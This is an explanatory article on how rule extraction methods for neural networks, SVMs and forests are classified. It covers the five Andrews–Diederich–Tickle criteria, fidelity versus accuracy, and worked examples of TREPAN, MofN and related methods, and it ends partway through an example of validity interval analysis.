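# Taxonomies of rule extraction algorithms: scope, dependence on the black box, and output format

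## Rule extraction and the need to sort its methods

Rule extraction turns a trained machine-learning model that people cannot read into rules that they can. The literature calls such a model a black box, whatever its type. The rules reproduce its behaviour, exactly or approximately, in a form that a doctor or a loan officer can check line by line. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant used neural networks as the knowledge base of expert systems and wrote a routine to explain their inferences. Later researchers extended the idea to other kinds of model. Their methods differ in what they need from the black box, the problems they apply to and the rules they produce. Surveys have mostly sorted them by the ADT taxonomy, five criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published for neural networks in 1995.

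### Black boxes and the rules that come out of them

A classifier is a function f that a learning algorithm builds from many examples. Each example pairs a list of features x (an applicant's age, the balance of a checking account) with a known answer y (good or bad credit risk). The function then gives answers for cases outside those examples. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) calls the task classification when the answer is one of a set of labels, and regression when it is a number on a continuous scale.

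Most work on rule extraction deals with three kinds of classifier. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Craven (1996) noted in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that typical networks already had hundreds or thousands of weights, and that the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others. A support vector machine (SVM) compares a new case with certain stored training examples, called support vectors, and adds up the weighted results. The comparison usually uses a non-linear function, which leaves no simple weight for each feature. An ensemble combines the outputs of many models. In a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, a person can follow a path through any one tree, but the forest's answer combines the outputs of many trees.

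Craven gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has five true-or-false inputs, and its output switches on when 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ is greater than 9, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Three rules describe it completely:

- if x₁ and x₂ and x₃, then on
- if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then on
- if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅, then on

In the second rule, x₁ and x₂ contribute 10, which exceeds the threshold, and neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower the sum. Without the condition "not x₅", the sum could drop to 6, so the rule would also cover inputs that leave the network off. Together, the three rules cover exactly the 8 of 32 possible inputs that switch the network on.

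Larger models rarely allow such a tidy result. Craven writes that, in general, an extracted rule describes, perhaps only approximately, conditions under which the model predicts a given class. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008) extracted five rules and a default from an SVM for German credit data. The first rule rejects applicants who rent their home and have a checking account below zero. The fourth, strangely, rejects applicants who have taken no previous loans or have repaid them all on time, provided that none of the first three rules applies. A credit officer can spot this oddity in the rule but would be unlikely to spot it in the SVM. The SVM itself may behave this way, or the extraction may have introduced the oddity, depending on how closely the rules follow the model.

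### The task and its two scores

Craven defines the task as follows: given a trained network and its training data, produce a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions. The same definition works for any black box. Let f be the model, x₁ to xₙ a set of cases, and R a rule set in whatever language the method uses. One way to write the task is to look for the R that minimises

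(1/n) · (number of cases where R(x) ≠ f(x)) + λ · size(R)

Here size(R) is the number of rules or conditions, and λ sets how much disagreement the user will accept to remove one of them. Other methods cap the size instead. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a network. In the paper's experiments, TREPAN stopped at 15 internal nodes.

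Size is a rough proxy for readability. Craven and Shavlik used it because they found comprehensibility hard to measure. Martens and colleagues ask whether four rules are as easy to read as a tree with four leaves, and find no settled answer.

The true answer y appears nowhere in this formula. An extracted rule set can therefore earn two separate scores on the same n test cases:

fidelity(R) = (number of cases where R(x) = f(x)) / n

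accuracy(R) = (number of cases where R(x) = y) / n

Zhou writes both as probabilities, with the same meaning. Suppose a model and its extracted rules each sort 100 test cases into two classes, with these invented results:

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 80 | 3 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 7 |

The rules agree with the model on 87 of the 100 cases, including 7 that both get wrong, so fidelity is 87%. The rules are correct on 90 cases, the 80 that both get right plus 10 that the model gets wrong, so their accuracy is 90%. Those 10 cases lower fidelity because the rules disagree with the model on them. The model's accuracy is 83%, so adjusting the rules until fidelity reaches 100% would reduce their accuracy to 83% as well.

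Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It disappears only when the model makes no errors. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN trees agreed with the networks they were extracted from on 94.1% of test cases and were right on 81.8%. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the trees' fidelity was 85.7%, lower than their accuracy of 87.6%, while the networks' accuracy was 90.6%. Since that task has two classes, the figures imply that only the trees were right on nearly 6% of cases and only the networks were right on nearly 9%.

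### Explaining the model or replacing it

Which score matters depends on why someone wants the rules. Martens and colleagues name two purposes. The first is to explain the black box. A user extracts rules, checks that their fidelity is high enough, studies them, and may keep using the SVM for the decisions. The second is to learn better rules than the raw data would yield. The black box cleans the data by relabeling every training example, and a rule learner works from the new labels.

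Martens and colleagues illustrate the cleaning with an artificial data set of two overlapping classes, on which an SVM reaches 90% accuracy. In the original data, points of both classes are mixed near the boundary. After each point's label is replaced with the SVM's prediction, the boundary separates the classes completely. Their conclusion that this removes all noise seems a little strong. The relabelling removes conflict between neighbouring examples, but wherever the SVM is wrong, the new label is wrong too, and the rule learner will learn the mistake.

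Even so, there is evidence that extracting rules from a black box can work better than learning them directly. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees from data. The extracted trees were more accurate on all four data sets, by 81.8% to 71.0% on heart disease and by smaller margins elsewhere, and the difference was statistically significant on three. They were also no larger. For recognising protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 internal nodes on average and TREPAN 10, although each TREPAN node may test several features at once. A second direct learner that also used such compound tests was still less accurate than TREPAN on every data set, so the form of the tests alone does not account for the gain. But the network was more accurate than the direct learners on all of these problems. Where it is not, Zhou advises using the other learner instead.

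Zhou makes nearly the same distinction between purposes under other names. Rule extraction "using" neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable system, and he would leave fidelity out of its evaluation. Rule extraction "for" neural networks aims at understanding the network, and there he would leave out accuracy. He regards the first as the field's principal goal, whereas Martens and colleagues call explanation the most common motivation. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extends Zhou's formulas to black boxes of any type and holds that there is no coherent compromise between the two aims. If the model stays in use, rules that outperform it are a problem because they hide the faults that the user needs to see.

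In one of Bewley's examples, decision trees learned to imitate car-driving programs. The largest scored over 99.9% on unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees, which imitated less exactly, were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Someone choosing a tree to drive the car should therefore pick a different one from someone who wants to study the driving program.

The argument is convincing about what a method should optimise, but it is a weaker reason to withhold one of the scores. Craven and Shavlik report both, and without both nobody could tell how often their trees were right where the networks were wrong.

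### Extraction and learning rules directly from data

Many programs learn rules or trees directly from examples, including C4.5 and CART, which learn trees, and RIPPER, which learns ordered lists of rules. Martens and colleagues do not count these programs as rule extraction "in the strict sense of the word" because they involve no black box. The rules that C4.5 learns from hospital records describe the patients, while extracted rules describe a black-box model of the patients.

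A change of labels is enough to turn one into the other:

1. Train the black box f on the original examples (x, y).
2. Replace every y with the model's own answer f(x).
3. If more cases would help, generate artificial ones and let f label them too.
4. Run the direct learner on the result.

Because the labels are now f's predictions, a learner designed to improve accuracy on them improves fidelity to f, with no change to its code. The artificial cases in step 3 compensate for a weakness of tree learners, which have fewer examples to work with as a tree grows deeper. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split, generating artificial ones when there were too few training cases.

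Martens and colleagues accordingly list CART and C4.5 among the methods for extracting rules from SVMs. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) use a newer name for this practice, oracle coaching. They classify the resulting models as "surrogate models" and reserve "rule extraction" for methods that produce explicit sets of rules. The older literature uses "rule extraction" for both.

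Their comparison of 12 methods for interpreting random forests also shows a limit of relabelling. A tree trained on a forest's predictions may agree with the forest almost everywhere and still rely on different variables. Fidelity measures only how often the outputs match, so it cannot detect this difference. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who just wants accurate rules, but it can mislead a medical researcher who reads the tree to learn which measurements the forest uses.

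### What a classification should do

Because there are many ways to extract rules from a model, a classification should help users choose a method. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that no method was best on every objective and that guidance on choosing among them remains limited. A classification should also help researchers compare methods with similar aims, because a method designed for compact output will look poor beside one designed for fidelity if they are compared only on fidelity. It can also expose gaps. In their overview, Martens and colleagues mark whether each of 20 algorithms handles classification, regression or both, and only five handle regression. The authors see little reason for this neglect, given that SVMs do just as well on regression tasks.

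A classification of rule extraction methods should have classes that do not overlap and that together cover every method. Readers should be able to place a method from its description, without running it, and learn something useful about the method from its placement.

Because categories overlap, the same method can appear under different labels. In 2005 Barakat and Diederich published a method that trains a decision tree on an SVM's support vectors. They call it "eclectic" in the title, using the ADT taxonomy's word for methods that mix two approaches. Martens and colleagues, whose table has no mixed class, list it as decompositional, meaning that it works from the model's internal parts. A reader who searches under only one of these labels will miss sources that use the other.

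The ADT taxonomy soon proved incomplete. Its three classes describe how a method treats the network, but none fitted the methods that turn a recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, into a diagram of states and transitions. According to Zhou, *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) added a fourth class. A class labelled "other" would have covered these methods, but it would not have told the reader how they treat the network.

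The third test excludes performance as a basis for sorting methods. TREPAN's fidelity was 85.7% on the promoter data and 95.9% on a set of congressional voting records, so whether it belonged in a class of "high-fidelity methods" would depend on the data. Computational demands raise a similar difficulty, and Martens and colleagues leave algorithmic complexity out of their scheme because it is hard to assess.

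Year of publication passes the first three tests but fails the fourth. What is worth knowing about a method depends on the user. A bank that can obtain an SVM's predictions but not its support vectors needs to know which methods need only predictions, and an engineer whose model predicts a temperature needs to know which methods handle regression.

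## The five criteria of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed three tasks: putting existing knowledge into a neural network before training, extracting rules from it afterwards, and using a network to refine rules that people already have. Their taxonomy describes a technique by five criteria:

- expressive power: the language of the rules, for example plain if-then rules or M-of-N rules, which fire when at least M of N listed conditions hold
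- translucency: how far the method looks at the network's internal parts
- specialised training regime: whether the network must have had a particular kind of training
- rule quality: how good the extracted rules are, on four measures
- algorithmic complexity: how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem

### Training regime or portability

Later accounts disagree about the third item. Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, cites the 1995 paper and lists "specialized network training schemes", along with a sixth item, the treatment of linguistic variables. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) also lists a specialised training scheme. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, lists "portability across multiple architectures". Diederich himself, citing the 1995 and 1998 papers together, also lists portability in his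 introduction to the 2008 book that contains the survey by Martens and colleagues.

Most probably, the 1995 paper used the training regime as the criterion, and the 1998 paper by Tickle, Andrews, Golea and Diederich introduced portability. One review, *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), instead credits portability to the 1995 paper. However, it describes a taxonomy "refined in 1998", and its full phrase is portability "across neural network architectures and training regimes", which looks like the older criterion merged into the newer one.

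Early extraction methods often required their own kind of network, which is why one of the criteria concerns training. RULEX, for example, works on a special network whose hidden units each respond to one region of the data, and its training procedure keeps some weights fixed. A hospital that already has a trained network would have to train a new one to use RULEX. BRAINNE adds the network's outputs to its inputs, retrains the enlarged network and looks for the original inputs whose weights changed little.

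Portability is how many types of model a method can handle without change. Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, is fairly portable even though it needs special training. It learns a decision tree for every unit in the network, then substitutes the trees' rules into one another until only the original inputs remain. The units must behave almost like on-off switches for this to work, so Al Iqbal trains the network with a much steeper activation function than usual. The network can still have any number of layers, and some connections may be missing.

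DEDEC works on a broad class of feedforward networks (those in which signals run only from input to output) that have been trained in the ordinary way. But it analyses the network's weights to find the important inputs, so it cannot run unchanged on a random forest.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "portability" in two senses. In their table of definitions, a method is portable if it does not require a modified network or special training. In their text, a portable method uses no internal information from the network. DEDEC would be portable under the first definition but not the second. The stricter sense also nearly repeats translucency, since both then depend on whether a method uses the network's internals.

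### The four measures of rule quality

Accuracy compares the rules with the true answers, and fidelity compares them with the network. The other two measures are consistency and comprehensibility.

A method is consistent if different training sessions of the network lead to rule sets that classify unseen cases in the same way. Suppose a bank trains the same network design twice, from different random starting weights, and extracts one rule each time:

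- session A: if the applicant rents and has no savings, reject
- session B: if the applicant is under 25 and has no savings, reject

Of 100 test applicants, both rules reject the same 20, rule A alone rejects 3 and rule B alone rejects 1. The rules agree on 96 applicants, so consistency is 96%. Consistency compares only the classifications, so the score is high even though one rule uses housing and the other uses age.

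A low consistency score may come from the networks rather than the extraction method. If the two networks classify 8 of the 100 applicants differently, two perfectly faithful rule sets will differ on the same 8. The method could raise its consistency only by making at least one rule set less faithful to its network.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) uses "consistency" in a different sense, calling a rule set consistent if its rules do not contradict each other. This property applies to a single rule set, whereas the ADT measure needs at least two training sessions.

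For comprehensibility, the ADT taxonomy counts the rules and the antecedents per rule. An antecedent is one condition in the "if" part. Craven's five-input network needed three rules with three antecedents each, but a single M-of-N rule covers the same 8 inputs:

- if x₁ and at least 2 of (x₂, x₃, not x₅), then on

This version has one rule and four basic conditions instead of three rules and nine conditions. Whether it is easier to understand depends on the reader. It is probably quicker for someone checking a single case, but someone who wants every combination that switches the network on has to work out the list that the three rules already give.

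Diederich similarly notes that ordinary rules can express the same knowledge as a few rules with many antecedents or as many rules with few. He finds it "far from obvious" that a small, short rule set always explains best, as is generally held. One user may want a single simple explanation, while another may want several rule sets from the same model to explore how it treats unfamiliar cases.

He therefore suggests borrowing two measures from research on search engines. Precision would be the share of extracted explanations that match what the user needs, and recall would be the share of all such explanations that the method extracts. Recall looks hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the useful explanations a model could yield.

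The counts still have some value. Diederich recalls that the rule traces of older expert systems explained little when the rules had hundreds of premises, and counting the premises would reveal this problem. Counts are much less informative about two short rule sets, and they don't measure whether the conditions mean anything to the reader.

### Conflicts between the measures

When the network gets a case wrong, a rule set cannot both match the network's output (fidelity) and give the correct answer (accuracy). Zhou and his colleagues had met this dilemma with an extraction algorithm they published, which produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. There was no basis in the four measures for preferring either configuration.

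Zhou proposes dropping either fidelity or accuracy, depending on the purpose of the extraction, and keeping the other three measures. Researchers who propose a method therefore have to say which purpose it serves. Zhou also criticises research that pursued fidelity alone as if that were the field's main goal.

The argument works for the pair he discusses, but fidelity and consistency can also conflict, and he keeps both as criteria for understanding a network. When two training sessions produce networks that disagree, as in the bank example, rules that follow each network faithfully cannot be fully consistent. Consistency seems no more relevant than accuracy to someone studying a particular network.

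### How hard extraction is

A rule for Craven's network can require each of the five inputs to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible "if" parts. With 20 inputs, there are about 3.5 billion. Many early methods search for combinations of weights that switch on a unit, and they keep the search manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule or trying the largest weights first.

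A problem with many candidates can still be easy if an algorithm can skip most of them. Golea, later a co-author of the 1998 paper, studied in 1996 whether such shortcuts exist. His main result, as Diederich summarises it, is that extracting the minimum expression in disjunctive normal form from a trained feedforward network is hard in the worst case. An expression in this form is a set of "and" rules joined by "or", like Craven's three rules, and the minimum is the shortest one that reproduces the network exactly.

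Golea also showed that an algorithm Craven and Shavlik published in 1994, before TREPAN, does not run in polynomial time in the worst case, meaning that its running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Single-layer networks avoid part of this difficulty, but finding the best M-of-N rule for such a network is also hard.

Zhou describes the hardness as NP-hardness. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. He adds that learning rules directly from data is in many cases NP-hard too, so doing without the network does not avoid the difficulty in those cases.

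These results assume that the user wants the shortest or best answer and that the method must work on every possible network. Practical methods relax these requirements. HERETIC's running time is proportional to n·h²·u, where n is the number of training cases, h the number of units in the largest layer and u the total number of units. It passes the combined rules to a program that shortens them using heuristics, so the result is not guaranteed to be the shortest possible.

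Alexander and Mozer match the weights of a single unit against templates, each representing a symbolic expression. They find the optimal match efficiently, in linear time when the expression joins its conditions by "and" or by "or". This need not contradict Golea, because the closest match to a unit's weights may not be the rule that best reproduces its behaviour. Units with similar weights can respond differently to some inputs.

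Even checking a rule can be hard. Wurm studied whether a given rule holds for every possible input of a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged. His proof starts from a logical formula, a list of clauses that must all be true together:

1. Build a network with one input per variable in the formula.
2. Choose its weights so that, for inputs between 0 and 1, the output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause.
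3. Consider the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1".

The rule holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast general method for checking rules would therefore decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Wurm obtains the same result for M-of-N rules.

A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to verify, but proving that none exists is difficult. Fidelity avoids the need for such a proof by measuring how often the rules and the network agree on a sample of test cases, so even a score of 100% does not prove that they agree on every input.

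### Sorting methods and grading results

Some of the five criteria classify methods, and others evaluate their results. A reader can apply the first kind from a published description, and the answer stays the same across data sets. The second kind requires training a model, running the method and scoring the rules. Andrews and colleagues mention a taxonomy for classifying techniques and, separately, criteria for evaluating their efficacy. The familiar list of five mixes the two, and Diederich calls all five "evaluation criteria".

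Expressive power is a criterion for sorting algorithms, although its name suggests a score. TREPAN, for example, produces a tree whatever data it receives. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* raises the fair objection that expressive power and rule quality depend strongly on each other. In the example above, switching to an M-of-N rule reduced three rules to one without changing what they covered, so comparing rule counts across rule languages partly compares the languages.

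Translucency also sorts methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic ones, and Al Iqbal considers it the most important of the five criteria. Later surveys seem to agree. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list seven surveys of rule extraction from feedforward networks. Apart from the 1995 and 1998 papers, all sort methods by how they treat the network, and none by the quality of their rules.

The training regime a method requires also does not depend on the data set. RULEX, for example, always needs its special network. Portability does not depend on the data set either, provided that the description lists the types of model the method accepts.

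Rule quality is a grade, and Zhou's algorithm received different grades when he changed only its configuration. A guarantee of quality is an exception because it follows from the method's design. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* presents an exact transformation of neural networks into decision trees, so the trees have 100% fidelity on every data set. TREPAN's limit on internal nodes similarly capped the size of its trees in advance. A taxonomy could therefore include a class for methods that guarantee exact fidelity.

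Algorithmic complexity can be used either to sort methods into classes or to grade them. A worst-case bound is a property of the algorithm and can separate methods that run in polynomial time from those that do not. A measured running time is a grade. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that complexity may also depend on the network's architecture, the number of input features and the number of rules extracted, the last of which is often known only after the run. The criterion can therefore sort only methods with a known bound.

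A survey arguably needs to report the results of methods as well as classify them. Tickle and colleagues describe the purpose of the taxonomy as systematic comparison, and a reader who finds twenty methods in the same class still needs their results to choose one.

Grades such as fidelity are worth reporting, but they should not be treated as classes. The statement "TREPAN produces trees" needs no further context, whereas a fidelity score means little without the black box, the data set and the configuration that produced it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues separate dimensions of the method from dimensions of the extracted rules, but this does not quite solve the problem, because the second group includes both the form of the rules and their accuracy, and usually only the form is known in advance.

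### The extension to recurrent networks

As the number of methods grew, *The truth is in there* (1997) argued that the field needed a rigorous taxonomy and showed that an existing scheme could cover newer methods for feedforward networks. The 1998 paper adapted the ADT taxonomy to other types of network, including recurrent networks, and to forms of explanation other than rules.

A recurrent network carries the values of its hidden units over from one item of a sequence to the next. An extraction method can build a finite-state automaton by grouping these patterns of values into a few states and recording which input leads from one state to another. For a network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, the automaton might have two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and every 1 would switch between them.

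Such a method looks inside the network, where each state is a pattern across the hidden units together. It is not decompositional, because it does not write rules for individual units and then combine them, and it is not eclectic, because it has no pedagogical element. It therefore belongs to a fourth class, which Zhou reports under the name "compositional".

The change affects other criteria too. Expressive power now has to include automata, and comprehensibility has to be measured differently, most naturally by counting states and transitions, because an automaton has no antecedents in the usual sense. In 2005 Jacobsson published a separate taxonomy for rule extraction from recurrent networks, which suggests that one additional class was not enough.

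## Translucency: decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods

Translucency, or how far a method looks inside the network, has three classes for feedforward networks:

- A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs.
- A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs.
- An eclectic method uses the network's architecture or weights to help a program that learns rules from examples.

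*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) quotes the 1995 definition of eclectic methods, which use internal knowledge "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". A symbolic learning algorithm is a program such as C4.5, whose results people can read.

Accounts differ on who named the three classes. Ras and colleagues write that Craven and Shavlik introduced the pedagogical approach in 1994, by treating extraction as learning the network's function, and that Andrews and colleagues named it. Al Iqbal credits Craven and Shavlik with the term "decompositional". However, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, Craven's 1996 survey divided methods into "global" and "local", so it is more likely that Andrews and colleagues coined all three names.

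### One rule by two routes

A unit with a bias of −3 and three true-or-false inputs, each with a weight of 2, switches on when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3 is greater than 0.

A decompositional method reads the weights. One true input brings the sum to −1 and two bring it to 1. Because the weights are equal, it does not matter which two are true, so the rule is:

- if at least 2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃), then on

A pedagogical method cannot see the weights, but it can try all eight inputs:

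| Inputs (x₁x₂x₃) | Unit's answer |
|---|---|
| 000 | off |
| 100, 010, 001 | off |
| 110, 101, 011 | on |
| 111 | on |

These answers lead to the same rule, so a reader could not tell from the rule alone how it was extracted. The class therefore describes the extraction method rather than the rule.

Decompositional and pedagogical methods both need much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Querying the black box on every combination of n true-or-false inputs takes 2ⁿ queries, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. Continuous inputs have too many possible values to query them all, so pedagogical methods have to sample.

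When the weights are unequal, a decompositional method can run a subset search. It tries single links into the unit, then pairs, then triples, and writes a rule for each set that is certain to switch the unit on. The signs of the weights reduce the search, because a link with a positive weight can appear in a rule only as "true" and one with a negative weight only as "not". Each link is therefore either in the rule or out of it, so twenty links give 2²⁰ sets, again 1,048,576, instead of the 3.5 billion possible "if" parts if the method ignores the signs. The method must repeat the search for every other unit.

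Limiting each rule to four conditions leaves only 6,195 sets to try for 20 links. Saito and Nakano used this limit in 1988, but their method still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

### Rules from the weights: MofN

That figure comes from *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993), which presents MofN, a decompositional method that largely avoids the subset search. MofN works on networks built from existing rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. A program called KBANN turns these rules into a network, ordinary training adjusts the weights, and MofN turns the trained network back into rules.

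MofN treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, so it uses only the number of them that are active. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on the method by Towell and Shavlik, gives the example of a unit Z with seven incoming links, A to G. Three weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1. The unit switches on when the weights of the active links sum to more than 10.9.

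1. Group links with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This gives A, C and F in one group and B, D, E and G in the other.
2. Give every link the average weight of its group, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect the unit. The four small links add at most 4.4. With one large link, the total reaches 10.5, which is still too low, while two large links reach 12.2 on their own. The small links therefore never matter. A second check removes groups that no training example needs.
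4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write the unit as a rule: if 6.1 × (number true among A, C, F) > 10.9, then Z.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible: if at least 2 of (A, C, F), then Z.

The last step may need several rules when two groups remain. For example, suppose a unit switches on when 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) exceeds 10. This takes three rules: at least two of the first group, or one of the first and two of the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would need more than five rules, MofN keeps the weights.

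Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with SUBSET, their own version of the subset search, on two DNA tasks. One was recognising promoters. The other was recognising splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The table gives fidelity on the training examples:

| Task | SUBSET | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | 86% | 93% |
| Promoters | 87% | 99% |

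The 99% looks slightly too high, since the paper also reports that MofN's rules agree with the network on promoters 98% of the time when the network is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Fidelity on training examples may also overstate fidelity on new ones.

The 10% figure matters more. On splice junctions, too, MofN's rules repeated only 31% of the network's wrong answers. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction removing weak links that had fitted quirks of the training data. Removing those links helps if the rules are to replace the network, but it makes the rules a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

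MofN also extracted far fewer rules. SUBSET extracted 322 rules for promoters on average, whereas MofN described a promoter network of about 3,000 links in nine rules. Several of the nine still contain weights, and Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky".

### Units that are neither on nor off

MofN treats each hidden unit as either on (activation 1) or off (activation 0). It needs this assumption because the rules for later units refer to earlier units as true or false. But a unit with the usual S-shaped activation function can take any value between 0 and 1.

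Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 0.6. The output unit gives each a weight of 1 and switches on above 1.5. Rounding raises both activations to 1, and 1 + 1 exceeds 1.5, so the unit-by-unit rules switch the output on. But the network computes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so its output stays off.

A steeper activation function pushes values towards 0 and 1. Towell and Shavlik make the function at least five times steeper when they retrain the biases. In the example, a fivefold slope would raise each 0.6 to about 0.88 and the sum to about 1.77, which switches the output on. The network would then agree with the rules only because it had changed, so the rules would be no more faithful to the original network. HERETIC's special training avoids this mismatch, but it means the method cannot be used on networks already trained in the ordinary way.

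ReLU units fit the assumption even less well, because their output has no upper limit and so no "fully on" value. EC-DT, the exact transformation from *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, is a decompositional method that handles these units without rounding. It builds a tree that tests, for each hidden unit in turn, whether the unit outputs zero or its weighted sum. Once each unit's state is known, the hidden layers reduce to a linear formula in the inputs, so each leaf reproduces the network exactly.

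The drawback is the size of the output. A network with ten hidden units, like those in the paper's experiments, has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, although the method discards contradictory ones. Each condition is an inequality that may involve every input. Not all decompositional methods assume discrete activations, contrary to what El Mekkaoui and colleagues write. The assumption belongs to methods that turn units into true-or-false statements, and EC-DT does not make it.

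### Rules from queries: TREPAN

Since TREPAN is pedagogical, it does not matter whether the hidden units are nearly binary. Craven and Shavlik use the network as an oracle, a source that gives the class of any case put to it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Ask the network to label all the training examples, and start with a tree that has a single node.
2. Choose the node whose expansion could increase fidelity most.
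3. If the node has too few examples, generate more and ask the network to label them.
4. Find the best question about a single feature, then try to extend it to an M-of-N question.
5. Create a child node for each answer. Query the network again to decide whether the child can remain a leaf.
6. Return to step 2 until no nodes are left to expand or the tree reaches its size limit.

For step 2, TREPAN scores each node n with

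f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node. Suppose one node receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 95% of them, while another receives 10% and agrees on 60%. The first scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and the second 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands the second first. This is called best-first growth. C4.5, by contrast, follows one branch down before it starts another.

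To generate an example, TREPAN draws a random value for each feature from a model of that feature's values in the training data. The example must also meet the conditions on the path to the node, so if one condition is that the patient is over 60, every generated patient is over 60. But TREPAN models each feature separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur in real patients. The tree may then use some of its limited nodes to imitate the network on cases that nobody needs explained.

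In step 4, TREPAN can add a condition to a question and either keep the number of conditions that must hold or raise it by one. For the three-input unit above, with all eight input combinations equally common, the search could go from "x₁" to "at least 2 of (x₁, x₂)" and then to "at least 2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃)". The last question separates the classes completely, so the tree needs only one internal node.

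A node remains a leaf if TREPAN is at least 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases reaching it belong to one class. On test cases, the trees gave these results:

| Task | Fidelity | Internal nodes (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 11.2 |

TREPAN's 85.7% for promoters is not directly comparable with MofN's 99%, because the two studies used different networks and different promoter data sets, and only TREPAN's figure comes from unseen cases.

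*Towards Interpretable ANNs* states that decompositional methods generally describe the link between inputs and outputs more accurately than pedagogical ones. This is true of EC-DT, but it can't be assumed of all decompositional methods. The rules extracted by SUBSET, which is also decompositional, matched the network on only 86% and 87% of training examples.

Al Iqbal objects to pedagogical methods on other grounds. They have to relearn a function the network has already learned, so he asks why one should not train the tree on the original data. TREPAN is more accurate than C4.5, which is a fairly strong reply, at least for problems where the network learns better than a tree.

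### Combining the two: DEDEC and Extended C-Net

Eclectic methods try to reduce the cost of relearning by using what the weights can tell them. DEDEC, which Tickle and colleagues developed, has two phases:

1. Analyse the weights to find which inputs the output depends on, and rank them.
2. Use the ranking to guide a symbolic learner, which produces rules that link inputs to outputs.

Ranking the inputs first can greatly reduce the number of queries. If a network has 20 true-or-false inputs and its weights indicate that only five matter, 32 queries cover every combination of those five, compared with 1,048,576 for all 20. But if the ranking misses an input that matters only in combination with another, the learner in the second phase may never use it.

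Extended C-Net, also from *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, divides the work by layer:

1. Run cases through a trained ReLU network and record the activations in the last hidden layer, along with the network's answers.
2. Train a C5 tree, a successor to C4.5, to predict the answers from those activations.
3. Build an EC-DT tree for the earlier hidden layers.
4. Use the weights to rewrite each condition on a hidden unit as an inequality in the inputs.

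Only the second step involves learning; the other steps are algebraic. In the paper's experiments, Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees, while EC-DT preserved fidelity better.

### A borderline case: validity interval analysis

Some methods use the network's weights but do not extract rules for individual units. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun argues against unit-by-unit extraction because a hidden unit often has no clear meaning on its own. Instead, his validity interval analysis checks whether a proposed rule holds for the network as a whole.

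The three-input unit shows how it works. To test the rule "if x₁ and x₂, then on":

1. Fix x₁ and x₂ at 1 and let x₃ take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Assume the opposite of the rule, that the unit is off. Its sum must then be 0 or less.
3. Work out which sums the weights allow. They run from 1 to 3.
4. The two ranges do not overlap, so the assumption is impossible and the rule is proved.

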